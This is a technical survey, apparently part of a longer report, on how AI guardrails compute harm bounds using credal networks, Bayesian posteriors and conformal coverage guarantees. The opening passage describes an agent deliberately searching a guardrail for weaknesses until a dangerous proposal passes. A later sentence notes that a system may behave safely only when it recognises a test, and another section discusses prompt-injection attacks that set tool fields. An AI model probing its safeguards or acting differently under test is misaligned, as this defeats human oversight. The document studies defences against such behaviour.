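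Errors in estimating the bound are a further problem for both kinds of guardrail. Suppose a neural network estimates the bound and mistakenly passes one in a thousand dangerous proposals, with independent errors. An agent that submits a thousand dangerous proposals then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Keeping this chance below 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. An agent that deliberately searched for the network's weaknesses would probably succeed much sooner than one that made random attempts.

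A risk budget does not prevent this, because it deducts only the estimated risk of the actions that pass, and that estimate is wrong here. The guardrail also needs to count the proposals it rejects. It could limit how many rejections it allows and return only a yes or no, since a numerical score would show the agent which changes bring a proposal closer to passing. It could also reject close variants of proposals it has already rejected. These measures would also hinder honest agents, which may need many attempts to find a plan that is both useful and safe.

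## What does each approach cost to compute?

A guardrail has to calculate its harm bound before the AI system acts, perhaps thousands of times a day. With three theories, the posterior average and the worst case each take a few multiplications. A model of a power grid or a hospital is usually far too large for exact calculation under either approach, so designers have to approximate. A harm bound that is too high makes the system less useful, but one that is too low can let a dangerous action through.

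### Why vertices multiply

A credal set defined by finitely many linear conditions is a shape with flat faces and corners, called vertices. Every member is a weighted average of the vertices, so the probability of harm is highest at one of them. A program can find this maximum by checking each vertex, or by working directly from the conditions with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

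Even a single credal set can have too many vertices to list. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a variable with m + 1 possible values, m of which each have a probability of at most 1/(m + 1). Those m conditions produce 2ᵐ vertices, so twenty conditions produce more than a million. Conversely, some sets with only 40 vertices need about a million conditions to describe them.

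A large model combines many credal sets, usually in a credal network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly depend on which others. Each variable has a table with one row for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Each row holds a credal set, rather than the single probability distribution it would hold in a Bayesian network.

Picking one distribution from every row gives a complete probabilistic model. In *Thirty years of credal networks*, Mauá and Cozman (2020) prove that every combination of the rows' vertices is a vertex of the combined credal set, and that the upper probability of any event occurs at one of these combinations. Ten yes-or-no components with four rows each have 40 rows in total. If each row allows a range of probabilities, its vertices are the two ends of that range, so there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

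Mauá and colleagues work through a small case adapted from Peter Walley. In a version about harm, two valves are each open with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and harm occurs if both are open or both are closed. If both probabilities are 0.6, the probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The other three combinations of endpoints give 0.5, so the upper probability is 0.52.

This calculation assumes strong independence, meaning that the valves are independent at every vertex. A weaker assumption, epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning the position of one valve leaves the range of probabilities for the other unchanged. One valve could then be open with probability 0.6 when the other is open and 0.5 when it is closed. Allowing this slight correlation raises the upper probability of harm to 5/9, or about 0.56.

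### How hard is the exact answer?

How hard it is to find the upper probability in a credal network depends on the network's shape and on the kind of independence. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for many other problems for which nobody has found one. In the table, a tree is a network in which each variable has at most one parent, and a polytree is one in which at most one path connects any two variables.

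| Network | Single distribution | Credal sets, strong independence | Credal sets, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree | Polynomial | NP-hard, but polynomial if every variable is yes-or-no | NP-hard |
| Any shape | Hard, unless the network is close to a tree | Harder still | Harder still |

De Campos and Cozman (2005) proved the polytree result for strong independence in *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks*. They also showed that, even for polytrees, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed error unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. Mauá and colleagues later proved that strong independence makes the problem NP-hard even in a tree where one variable has three values and all the others have two. When the network's shape is unrestricted, there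 are exponentially many combinations of vertices, and calculating the probability of harm for just one of them can be hard.

Some of the calculations a guardrail needs are easier. Suppose a machine's hidden state keeps changing and sensors measure it imperfectly. Mauá and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can bound the probability of the latest state given all the readings so far, and that both kinds of independence give the same bounds.

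Computational hardness also means that some valid harm bounds probably have no short certificate. In a polytree, one combination of vertices is enough to show that the upper probability exceeds a threshold, but proving a bound requires showing that no combination gives a probability above it. If every true bound of this kind had a short certificate, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most computer scientists believe they are different. A looser bound for the same model may still have a short certificate.

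### When the worst case can be found one state at a time

The interval Markov model of a power grid avoided the explosion of vertices because the adversary's choice in the strained state did not restrict its choice in the normal state. This independence is called rectangularity. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed how to exploit it in robust Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses actions and a credal set describes where each action may lead.

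As in the grid calculation, the program works backwards from the last step and finds the adversary's best choice for each state separately. With 1,000 states and three vertices in each credal set, it therefore checks 3,000 vertices per step for each action instead of about 10⁴⁷⁷ combinations. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that, for some credal sets based on likelihood or entropy, the robust calculation takes almost no longer than the ordinary one.

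Many real constraints are not rectangular. If a machine fails with the same unknown probability p every day, fixing p for Monday also fixes it for Tuesday. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved that evaluating even a fixed policy is NP-hard when the credal sets can have such links. Links between different actions in the same state are tractable, but the best policy may then have to choose actions at random.

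Designers can restore rectangularity by ignoring the links, which enlarges the credal set. The bound stays valid but may become useless, as in the earlier machine example, where it rose to 1.

Even a rectangular model becomes unmanageable if it has too many states, and thirty yes-or-no components have more than a billion joint states. A credal network can describe those components compactly, but calculating with it may still be NP-hard.

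Learning such a model from experience is harder than calculating with a known one. Appel and Kosoy point out that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a game between the agent and an adversary. These games have an efficient learning algorithm whose regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, but the agent has to see the adversary's moves. In infra-Bayesian learning, the agent normally can't see them, and it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can match that growth rate without them.

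### Erring outward or inward

An outer approximation replaces a credal set with a simpler set that contains it. This never lowers the upper probability, so a valid harm bound stays valid. For example, the credal set for epistemic irrelevance always contains the one for strong independence. If designers believe in strong independence but the exact calculation in a tree would take too long, they can efficiently compute the epistemic bound instead. In the two-valve example, they would report a bound of 0.56 instead of 0.52.

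Another method, branch and bound, divides the credal set into regions and calculates an upper limit on the maximum in each. If time runs out, the largest remaining limit is still a valid bound. Mauá and Cozman note that solvers for this kind of problem remain slow and can be numerically unstable.

Outer approximations can give much wider intervals than exact computation. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) tested a family of these approximations on chains of variables, where the exact answer is easy to compute. Even after improvements that tightened them, the intervals were often too wide to be practical, except in special settings.

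An inner approximation uses a smaller set, so it can miss the worst case. Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, tested one on 378 randomly generated networks with at most ten variables. Their method repeatedly replaces the two closest vertices with their midpoint until a chosen number of vertices remain. The midpoint lies inside the original set, so this can lower the upper probability but never raise it.

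| Method | Speed compared with the exact algorithm | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at most 10 vertices | 87 times faster | 0.0011 |
| Keep at most 5 vertices | 147 times faster | 0.0045 |
| Optimise one variable at a time | 32 times faster | 0.0058 |

The last method can also give a range narrower than the true one, because it can stop at a combination that no single change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. An error of 0.0011 is eleven times the limit in Dalrymple's example specification, which capped the probability of harm at one in 10,000.

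A designer can make an inner approximation safe by adding its largest possible error to the result. Mauá and Cozman describe an algorithm that keeps the error within any chosen bound ε if the network is close to a tree and its variables have few values. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, but in practice the algorithm is about as slow as the exact method.

### Training a network to approximate a posterior

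A Bayesian guardrail has to sum over theories. The exploding-bandit experiment had only 1,024 theories, so the program could update every posterior exactly. There are more than 10³⁰ possible theories of up to 100 bits, which is too many for any computer to go through.

Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference in their harm-bound paper. Developers train a neural network once, which takes a lot of compute, to output approximate posterior probabilities or to sample theories in proportion to those probabilities. Each later question then needs only one or a few runs of the network.

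One such network is the generative flow network, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2021. It builds a theory in small steps, for example by adding one causal arrow at a time to a diagram. Each finished theory has a score, its prior multiplied by its likelihood, which is easy to calculate. Its posterior is that score divided by Z, the sum of all theories' scores, and nobody can calculate Z directly.

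Under a training objective called trajectory balance, which Nikolay Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022, the network treats Z as a number to learn. For each route by which it builds a theory, training reduces

loss = (ln[Z × P(route)] − ln[score × P(route | theory)])²

P(route) is the probability that the network takes those steps. P(route | theory) divides a theory's score among the orders in which the network could have built it, so it sums to 1 over all routes to that theory. If the loss is zero on every route, then Z × P(route) = score × P(route | theory). Summing this equation over all routes to one theory gives Z × P(theory) = score. The network therefore draws each theory with exactly its posterior probability, without anyone adding up the scores of all the theories.

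The guarantee requires zero loss on every route, including routes never visited in training. Theories A, B and C have scores in the ratio 90:9:1, so the correct Z is 100 in these units. If the network never happens to build C during training, it can settle on a Z of 99 and draw A with probability 90/99 and B with probability 9/99. Its loss is then zero on every route it has visited, and the training record contains no sign of the missing theory.

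Developers can make the network explore by forcing it to take some random steps. These steps would soon find C among three theories, but are unlikely to find one particular theory among 10³⁰.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The 2026 Scientist AI design trains its Predictor to give posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. The Predictor does not start from an existing language model, so developers would need the computing power to train it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that a successful Predictor would keep the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction, using the same architecture, data and computing power as a standard language model, but they do not test this claim.

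The training data are fixed, so new observations enter the posterior only through another training run, although a guardrail can include recent facts in a question. This saves computation between runs, whereas the exact posterior in the 2024 theorem is updated after every observation.

In use, the Predictor can answer on its own in a single run or with help from a second network, the Explainer. To judge whether an answer would cause harm, the Explainer might propose statements such as "the user is planning a burglary". The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and how likely harm is in each case, and the system averages the results over several sets of proposals. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation. An exact average over just 50 yes-or-no statements would involve about 10¹⁵ combinations.

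A small number of samples works poorly when most of the danger comes from an unlikely theory. If the system draws ten theories at random from the posterior over A, B and C, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing C, and its estimate is then usually well below the correct 0.0038. The system needs about 2,700 draws to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the correct figure. An Explainer that proposed dangerous theories more often could use fewer draws, if the system corrected the average for the oversampling.

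Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the task of measuring how far limited computing power will keep the Predictor from the exact posterior.

### Why a worst case is harder to approximate than an average

In the earlier harm-bound paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that the plausible set, which contains the theories with a high enough posterior, is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. For example, the flow network that missed C gives an average probability of harm of 0.0018 instead of 0.0038, about half the correct figure. If α is 0.006, so that C belongs in the plausible set, the network gives a worst-case bound of 0.01 instead of 0.2, which is too low by a factor of 20.

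Leaving out theories with a total posterior of ε lowers the average probability of harm by at most ε, because no theory gives harm a probability above 1. But leaving out a single theory with a posterior of one in a million can lower the worst-case probability of harm from 1 to almost 0.

Finding such theories by random sampling takes many draws. About 300 draws give a 95 per cent chance of seeing C at least once. A true theory of 20 bits required an α of about 0.00000005, and a theory with a posterior that low would take about 60 million draws for the same chance.

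A program could stop searching early if it could establish that the remaining theories were too improbable to matter. Suppose it has found A and B, which together have 99 per cent of the posterior. Any other theory has at most 1 per cent, so if α is 0.016, no other theory can belong to the plausible set. But calculating these percentages requires the correct value of Z. The flow network that learned 99 instead of 100 would wrongly assign all of the posterior to A and B.

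Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for cautious theories directly by sampling at a low temperature, which means raising each theory's score to a high power so that the highest scores dominate. If the score is the posterior multiplied by the probability of harm, C already accounts for 53 per cent of draws, compared with 1 per cent under the posterior. Raising the scores to the tenth power increases its share to more than 99.9 per cent. The sampler must take the proposed action as an input, because the highest-scoring theory may differ between actions. It must also have learned to generate C.

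When a Bayesian guardrail searches theories one at a time, its harm bound can rise as it finds theories that predict more harm, so stopping too soon leaves the bound too low. Branch and bound on a credal set starts with a high bound and lowers it, so stopping too soon overestimates the harm, which is the safer error. A Bayesian guardrail could have the same advantage if it could prove limits for whole families of theories at once, for instance that no theory in a family has both a posterior above α and a harm probability above 0.01. Bengio originally preferred such a proof, but the harm-bound paper leaves efficient search as an open problem.

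### Neural networks that output sets

Several hybrids use neural networks to produce credal sets. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), Michele Caprio and colleagues start with several priors and several likelihoods and approximate a posterior for every pair. The credal set consists of all mixtures of these posteriors. With five priors and four likelihoods, the method requires 20 approximate posteriors.

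Kaizheng Wang, Fabio Cuzzolin and colleagues reduced the computation needed in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Each of their networks classifies images and outputs two numbers per class, which determine a lower and an upper probability. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples and the lower probabilities to the hardest ones. An ensemble combines the ranges from five such networks. The same group's *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2025) needs no special training. For each class, it uses the smallest and largest probabilities predicted by an existing ensemble or Bayesian neural network as the range.

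These methods need much less computation than exact credal inference, but their ranges reflect only what the trained networks have learned. Suppose one training run in ten would produce a network that detects a particular danger. Five independent runs would then have a 59 per cent chance of all missing it, and getting that chance below 5 per cent would take 29 runs. Building a credal set from an ensemble therefore does not produce an outer approximation.

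Published tests of these methods differ enormously in size:

| Method | Size of the test |
|---|---|
| Exact inference in credal networks | Up to 10 variables with two or three values each |
| Exact posterior and plausible set | 1,024 theories |
| Flow network over causal diagrams | 20 variables, with about 10⁷² possible diagrams |
| Credal deep ensemble | Images in 1,000 classes, using five networks |

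Cabañas and Antonucci kept their networks small so that exact answers would be quick to compute. The flow-network test comes from *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, who could compare their network with the exact posterior only for diagrams of five variables. There are 29,281 such diagrams. With 20 variables, nobody can list the diagrams that the network has missed, so the test cannot show whether a worst-case search over the network's samples would be safe.

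## Can guarantees of long-run coverage replace both?

A credal set and a posterior both start from a description of how the world might work, and their harm bounds can fail if that description leaves out the truth. Engineers often put an upper bound on a failure rate without such a description, by running many tests and counting the failures. They rely on coverage, which is how often a statistical procedure's bounds are correct in the long run. This method requires no prior or list of theories, but it does require assumptions about how the tests relate to later use.

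### Counting harmless trials

Suppose an AI system performs an action n times, and each trial independently causes harm with the same unknown probability p. The probability that all n trials are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05, which is approximately

−ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

So 300 harmless trials give an upper limit of 1 per cent. Reaching Dalrymple's example limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none causes harm, or about 47,000 if one does.

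The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit, not how likely a system that passes is to be safe. Suppose developers test 1,000 systems whose true harm rates are all just above one in 10,000. About 50 will complete 30,000 trials without harm, and the stated limit will be too low for all of them. The guarantee still holds, because the limit is wrong for only about 5 per cent of the systems tested. To work out how likely a system that passes is to be safe, one needs to know how common dangerous systems are, which amounts to a prior.

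The rule is least useful for catastrophes. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 30,000 trials will cause about three catastrophes. Developers could run the trials in a simulator, but they would still need a world model. The trials must also resemble later use. Tests on summer roads do not put an upper bound on the accident rate on ice, and an AI system that can recognise a test may behave safely only during tests.

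### Conformal prediction

The rule of three gives one limit for all cases, while conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, gives each case its own limit. Conformal prediction also replaces the assumption of independence with a weaker one, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable.

Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and a hospital wants an upper limit on the drop for the next patient.

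1. The hospital sets aside 99 past patients whose records played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, it subtracts the predicted fall from the actual fall. This score measures how far the model underestimated the effect.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest, called the calibration quantile. Suppose this is 8 units.
4. It adds the quantile to the next prediction. If the model predicts a fall of 12 units, the upper limit is 20.

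If the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the quantile only if it is among the five largest, so the probability that the limit fails is at most 5 per cent. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model has larger scores and therefore looser limits.

For an error rate of α and n past cases, the hospital would take the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If α is one in 10,000 and there are fewer than 9,999 past cases, this rank exceeds n and the method gives no finite limit.

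Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to a guardrail with adjustable strictness. Developers collect n past actions and check how many harmful ones the guardrail would have allowed at each setting. If H is this number, they choose the least strict setting for which

(H + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next action is harmful too. With 999 past actions and an α of 1 per cent, the guardrail may allow up to nine harmful ones. The probability that the next action is both allowed and harmful is then at most 1 per cent. But if the guardrail allows only one action in twenty, up to a fifth of the allowed actions could be harmful.

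The developers must also know which past actions were harmful, including any that a guardrail should block. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate mobile phone apps. It aims to keep the rate of harm from the actions the agent executes within a budget set by the user.

### The average and the case at hand

A coverage guarantee can hold on average while failing badly for the cases that matter most. If a bound fails in 1 per cent of routine cases and 41 per cent of unusual ones, and nine cases in ten are routine, it fails in 5 per cent of cases overall. Bengio and colleagues saw the same pattern in the exploding-bandit experiment when α was large, where the harm bound was usually valid overall but usually too low for dangerous arms.

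Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, a method generally can't guarantee coverage for every individual case unless its limits are too wide to be useful. Developers can instead calibrate separately for a few groups of cases.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that call software tools. An email tool needs a recipient and a message. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the message but should never set the recipient. Suppose an agent fills in 10,000 fields, of which 100 are recipients, and attackers set 50 of the recipients. The overall failure rate is only 0.5 per cent, although half of the recipients are wrong.

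Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own threshold and risk budget. They tested the method with six language models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Their method stayed within the separate budgets more consistently than the others they compared, including when the attacks adapted to it. The formal guarantee is narrower than this result because it holds only if the data are exchangeable or the method is recalibrated after a change.

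Separate thresholds also need more data. A limit of one in 1,000 for each of ten types of field requires at least 999 examples of each type, and the most dangerous fields may be the rarest.

### When conditions change

If developers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restores the conformal guarantee when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Reweighting does not help with a situation that never occurred in the past data, because there are no such cases to give more weight to.

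Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the error rate used to calculate the next limit after seeing whether the last one failed:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − failure)

Here failure is 1 if the last limit was too low and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The next limit becomes more cautious after a failure and slightly less cautious after a success. With a target failure rate of 5 per cent and a γ of 0.005, the share of failures over 10,000 steps must be within about 1.9 percentage points of the target, even if an adversary chooses the data.

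This is a strong result for forecasting electricity demand, where an error today can improve tomorrow's forecast. It offers little protection against an irreversible catastrophe, because the method becomes more cautious only after a limit has failed.

### Limits that hold at every moment

An ordinary 95 per cent interval is designed for a single look at the data. Developers who recalculate it as results arrive have several chances to be wrong. With five evenly spaced looks, the probability of at least one error is about 14 per cent. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced a method that avoids this problem in 1967, called a confidence sequence. It is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however long the series continues.

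The developers can construct a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler for each possible harm rate p. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on every trial at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. The developers discard p if its gambler ever reaches £20. By Ville's inequality, a gambler betting at fair odds has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, so the developers have at least a 95 per cent chance of never discarding the true rate.

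A gambler starts with £1 and bets everything on no harm in each trial, at odds that would be fair if the probability of harm were p. After n harmless trials the gambler has £1/(1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches £20 when n is about 3/p. The 3/n limit is therefore valid at every moment until the first harm. That harm bankrupts every gambler still betting, whatever their p, so further trials can never tighten the limit.

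The gamblers can hedge by betting half their money on no harm and spreading the rest across strategies suited to every possible harm rate. They then need about 37,000 harmless trials instead of 30,000 to establish an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the harm rate, but they can keep learning after a harm occurs.

### Scientist AI's bound as a confidence sequence

The gamblers can also bet against whole theories. Suppose one of them bets against a theory using the posterior predictive as a forecast, at odds that would be fair if the theory were true. The gambler's money at any time is then

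prior of the theory / posterior of the theory

If the theory is true, its posterior therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. Bengio and colleagues' plausible set is based on this result, so it is a confidence sequence whose members are theories instead of numbers, even though they construct it using a posterior.

Its failure probability δ is also a frequency. If the same true theory generated the data in many separate worlds, the plausible set would at some point exclude that theory in at most a fraction δ of them. The prior serves as a betting strategy and need not describe how often each theory is true. A bad prior makes the set larger, but the set remains valid as long as the true theory has positive prior probability and α is small enough.

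The betting argument also suggests keeping every theory whose posterior is more than δ times its own prior. Unlike the limit on α, this rule does not depend on the unknown prior of the true theory. In 2020, Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed confidence sequences from the ratio of posterior to prior. In the three-theory example, the posteriors are 2.7, 0.27 and 0.03 times the priors, so with δ at 0.05 the rule keeps A and B and gives a harm bound of 0.01.

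However, this rule cannot exclude a theory for being far-fetched. If a successful theory is extended with the claim that some untried action is certain to kill people, the new theory has the same ratio of posterior to prior as the original, no matter how strange the claim is. The rule keeps both theories, so the harm bound for the action is 1. Bengio and colleagues' rule eventually excludes such theories as the added claims get longer, because their priors become too small. A guardrail that allows untried actions therefore relies on its prior as well as on coverage.

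### From coverage to a credal set

Confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage can also supply the credal sets that a Safeguarded AI verifier needs. Engineers record how often a system moves from one state to another, then calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. These intervals define an interval Markov model, and the verifier can find the worst case for that model.

In the earlier power-grid example, experts specified the ranges, and the upper probability of a blackout within two steps was 0.0059. Suppose the engineers instead observe 10,000 independent steps from the normal state, of which 400 lead to the strained state and none to a blackout. If they allow each limit a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the probability of strain is at most about 0.044 and the probability of a blackout is at most about 0.00037. They keep the earlier limit of 0.05 for a blackout from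 the strained state. The upper probability of a blackout within two steps is then

0.00037 + 0.044 × 0.05 + 0.956 × 0.00037 ≈ 0.0029

This is half the earlier bound. If the earlier limit for the strained state is right, the new bound is valid with 95 per cent confidence.

A large model needs many intervals, but the data requirement grows much more slowly than the number of intervals. With 10,000 intervals and a total error probability of 5 per cent, each interval can have an error probability of 0.000005. The upper limit for a transition that never occurred in n observations is then about 12/n, compared with 3/n for a single interval, so reaching the same limit takes about four times as many observations. Rare states are a bigger obstacle, because engineers may never observe a grid in the condition that precedes a major blackout.

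Thom Badings and colleagues applied this approach in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2022). They divided a continuous system, such as a drone flying in turbulence, into a finite number of regions. They used samples of the random disturbances to calculate intervals for the probability of moving between regions. A verification program then found a controller and a lower limit on its probability of reaching a target safely. The method handled models with millions of states or transitions.

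The intervals cover uncertainty from limited samples but not a mistake in the model's structure. If the states leave out the age of the transformers, for example, more data would only narrow the intervals around an average over old and new equipment.

### The false confidence theorem

Some statisticians use coverage to criticise Bayesian estimates of risk. Their main example is an operator deciding whether to move a satellite that is due to pass close to another. Tracking gives an uncertain estimate of how far apart the two will be. The usual method treats this uncertainty as a probability distribution centred on the estimate and calculates how much of it falls within the collision distance. This distribution amounts to a Bayesian posterior with a prior that treats all positions as equally likely.

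In *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) studied why worse tracking can make satellites seem safer. When the uncertainty is large, the probability distribution is so spread out that very little of it falls within the collision distance. If the standard deviation of the error is ten times the collision distance, the calculated probability of safety is at least 99.5 per cent, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. Once the standard deviation is about 34 times the collision distance, the calculated probability of collision can no longer reach 0.00044, a warning threshold that NASA has used, so even satellites on a collision course would not trigger a warning.

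Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects heading for a direct hit, with a collision distance of 10 metres and a standard deviation of error of 100 metres in each direction. In 2 per cent of cases, the calculated probability of collision was below one in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing a warning. That is 200 times the miss rate someone would expect if they thought the threshold meant missing one collision in 10,000.

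The theorem generalises the problem to any posterior with a bounded density over a continuous quantity. Whatever the true value is, some false claim receives a posterior probability arbitrarily close to 1 in an arbitrarily large share of possible data sets. The proof takes a small interval around the true value. Because the density is bounded, shrinking the interval eventually makes its posterior probability tiny in nearly all data sets. The claim that the true value lies outside the interval is false, but its posterior probability is then close to 1 in nearly all data sets.

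Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position and acting if the two regions overlap. A region that extends four standard deviations misses the true position with a probability of about 0.00113. Since either region can miss, the operator fails to detect at most 0.227 per cent of collision courses, however poor the tracking is.

### How Bayesians reply

Several commenters on *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saw no paradox. Space is vast and satellites are small, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. One compared the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, it was reasonable to be almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle.

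This is a good reply if the prior matches the real frequencies. Among many encounters with a calculated collision probability of one in 10,000, about one in 10,000 will then end in a collision. The critics look only at encounters that really are on a collision course, which an operator cannot pick out in advance. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), which supports the critics, accepts that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

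For satellites, operators could estimate the prior from past encounters. Carpenter and colleagues tried this and obtained an average miss distance of about 5.3 kilometres, but they suspected that numerical problems had made it too small. They also limited the uniform prior to the region that operators search for close approaches, which usually changed the result very little. A new kind of AI system may have no comparable record of past cases.

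The bullet-hole reply is weaker when the false claim matters. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, acknowledges that the original theorem proves only that such claims exist. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the problem is worst when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one example, they estimated the ratio of two averages from 100 noisy measurements of each. The true ratio was 10, but in more than 80 per cent of simulated data sets, the posterior gave the range from 6 to 14 a probability of at most 0.05. The probability of harm in a complex system is often a non-linear function of several unknowns too.

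A non-Bayesian solution is a confidence distribution, which resembles a posterior but has guaranteed coverage. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, considered satellites that collide if they come within 2 units of each other. With an estimated distance of 5 units and a standard error of 2.5, the confidence in a collision from the confidence distribution was 0.22, while the Bayesian probability was just under 0.05.

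Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this protection covers only claims that a quantity lies on one side of a given value. When the true distance was 2, the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. Their remedy gives every possible value a plausibility. The support for a claim is one minus the plausibility of the most plausible value that would make it false. The support for a claim and the support for its opposite can add up to less than one, so these numbers are lower probabilities, and the method leads back to credal sets.

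Avoiding false confidence also has drawbacks. Carpenter and colleagues warn that satellite operators may face hundreds of false alarms a year, and that each manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the mission. They compared the usual collision probability with a test that controls the rate of missed collisions, using 19,317 real encounters that they altered to create both hits and misses. When hits and misses were hard to tell apart, the test detected more hits than the collision probability did at the same rate of false alarms. Both methods performed well in easier cases. The number of false alarms in everyday operation remains to be measured.

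The theorem does not apply directly to Bengio and colleagues' countable list of theories, where the truth has a positive prior. There, the limit on how far the truth's posterior can fall also limits the combined posterior of all the false theories. But this limit is weak if the truth's prior is small. With a prior of one in a million and a δ of 0.05, the false theories can have a combined posterior of 99.999995 per cent.

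## Can one representation be translated into the other?

The plausible set in Scientist AI is a finite list of theories, each a probability distribution. A designer can turn the list into a credal set by taking its convex hull, which adds every weighted average of the theories. A designer can also widen the prior, put weights on credal sets or pass the theories to a verifier. Each method loses some of the original information.

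### The plausible set as a credal set

With α at 0.016, the plausible set in the three-theory example contains A and B. A mixture that gives A a weight of w has a harm probability of

w × 0.001 + (1 − w) × 0.01

This is highest, at 0.01, when all the weight is on B. The same is true with more theories, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The upper probability of harm in the convex hull therefore equals Scientist AI's bound, and a verifier that covered the whole hull would compute the same number.

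*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the robust Bayesian reading of a credal set, in which the set contains the true distribution. The hull contains it whenever the true theory is plausible, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ under the assumptions of Bengio and colleagues. A credal set that experts write down comes with no such bound on the probability that it excludes the true distribution.

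The hull loses the posterior weights. A is ten times as probable as B, so their weighted average harm probability is about 0.0018. If B were ten times as probable as A, the average would be about 0.0092, but the hull would be the same. The weights don't affect the bound, but they are needed to work out how likely the worst case is.

The translation also has to treat each theory as a distribution over whole histories. If a modeller instead forms a separate hull for each day, an adversary can switch theories between days. This loosens the bound, as in the earlier example of a machine with a fixed but unknown failure rate.

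### A set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis keeps the weights but replaces the single prior with a set. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) explains that although a strict Bayesian sees no problem of robustness, many people doubt that anyone can specify a prior exactly. The analyst therefore picks a class of sensible priors and reports the range of answers they give. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) notes that the same method can cover a class of likelihoods.

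In the earlier example, the designers required each of the three theories to have a prior of at least 0.1. The permitted priors form a triangle. Each vertex gives one theory a prior of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The likelihoods are in the ratio 90:9:1.

| Prior on A, B, C | Posterior on A, B, C | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.986, 0.012, 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.552, 0.442, 0.006 | 0.0062 |
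| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.841, 0.084, 0.075 | 0.0166 |

No other permitted prior gives a result outside this range. The posterior probability of harm is one linear function of the prior divided by another, so along a straight line between two priors it only rises, only falls, or stays constant. Its highest and lowest values therefore occur at vertices of the credal set.

The result depends heavily on the minimum weight. A minimum of 0.2 lowers the upper probability to about 0.008, while a minimum of 0.01 raises it to about 0.10. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* recommends sets of priors that come close to ignorance without including every prior, because nothing can be learned from data when every prior is included.

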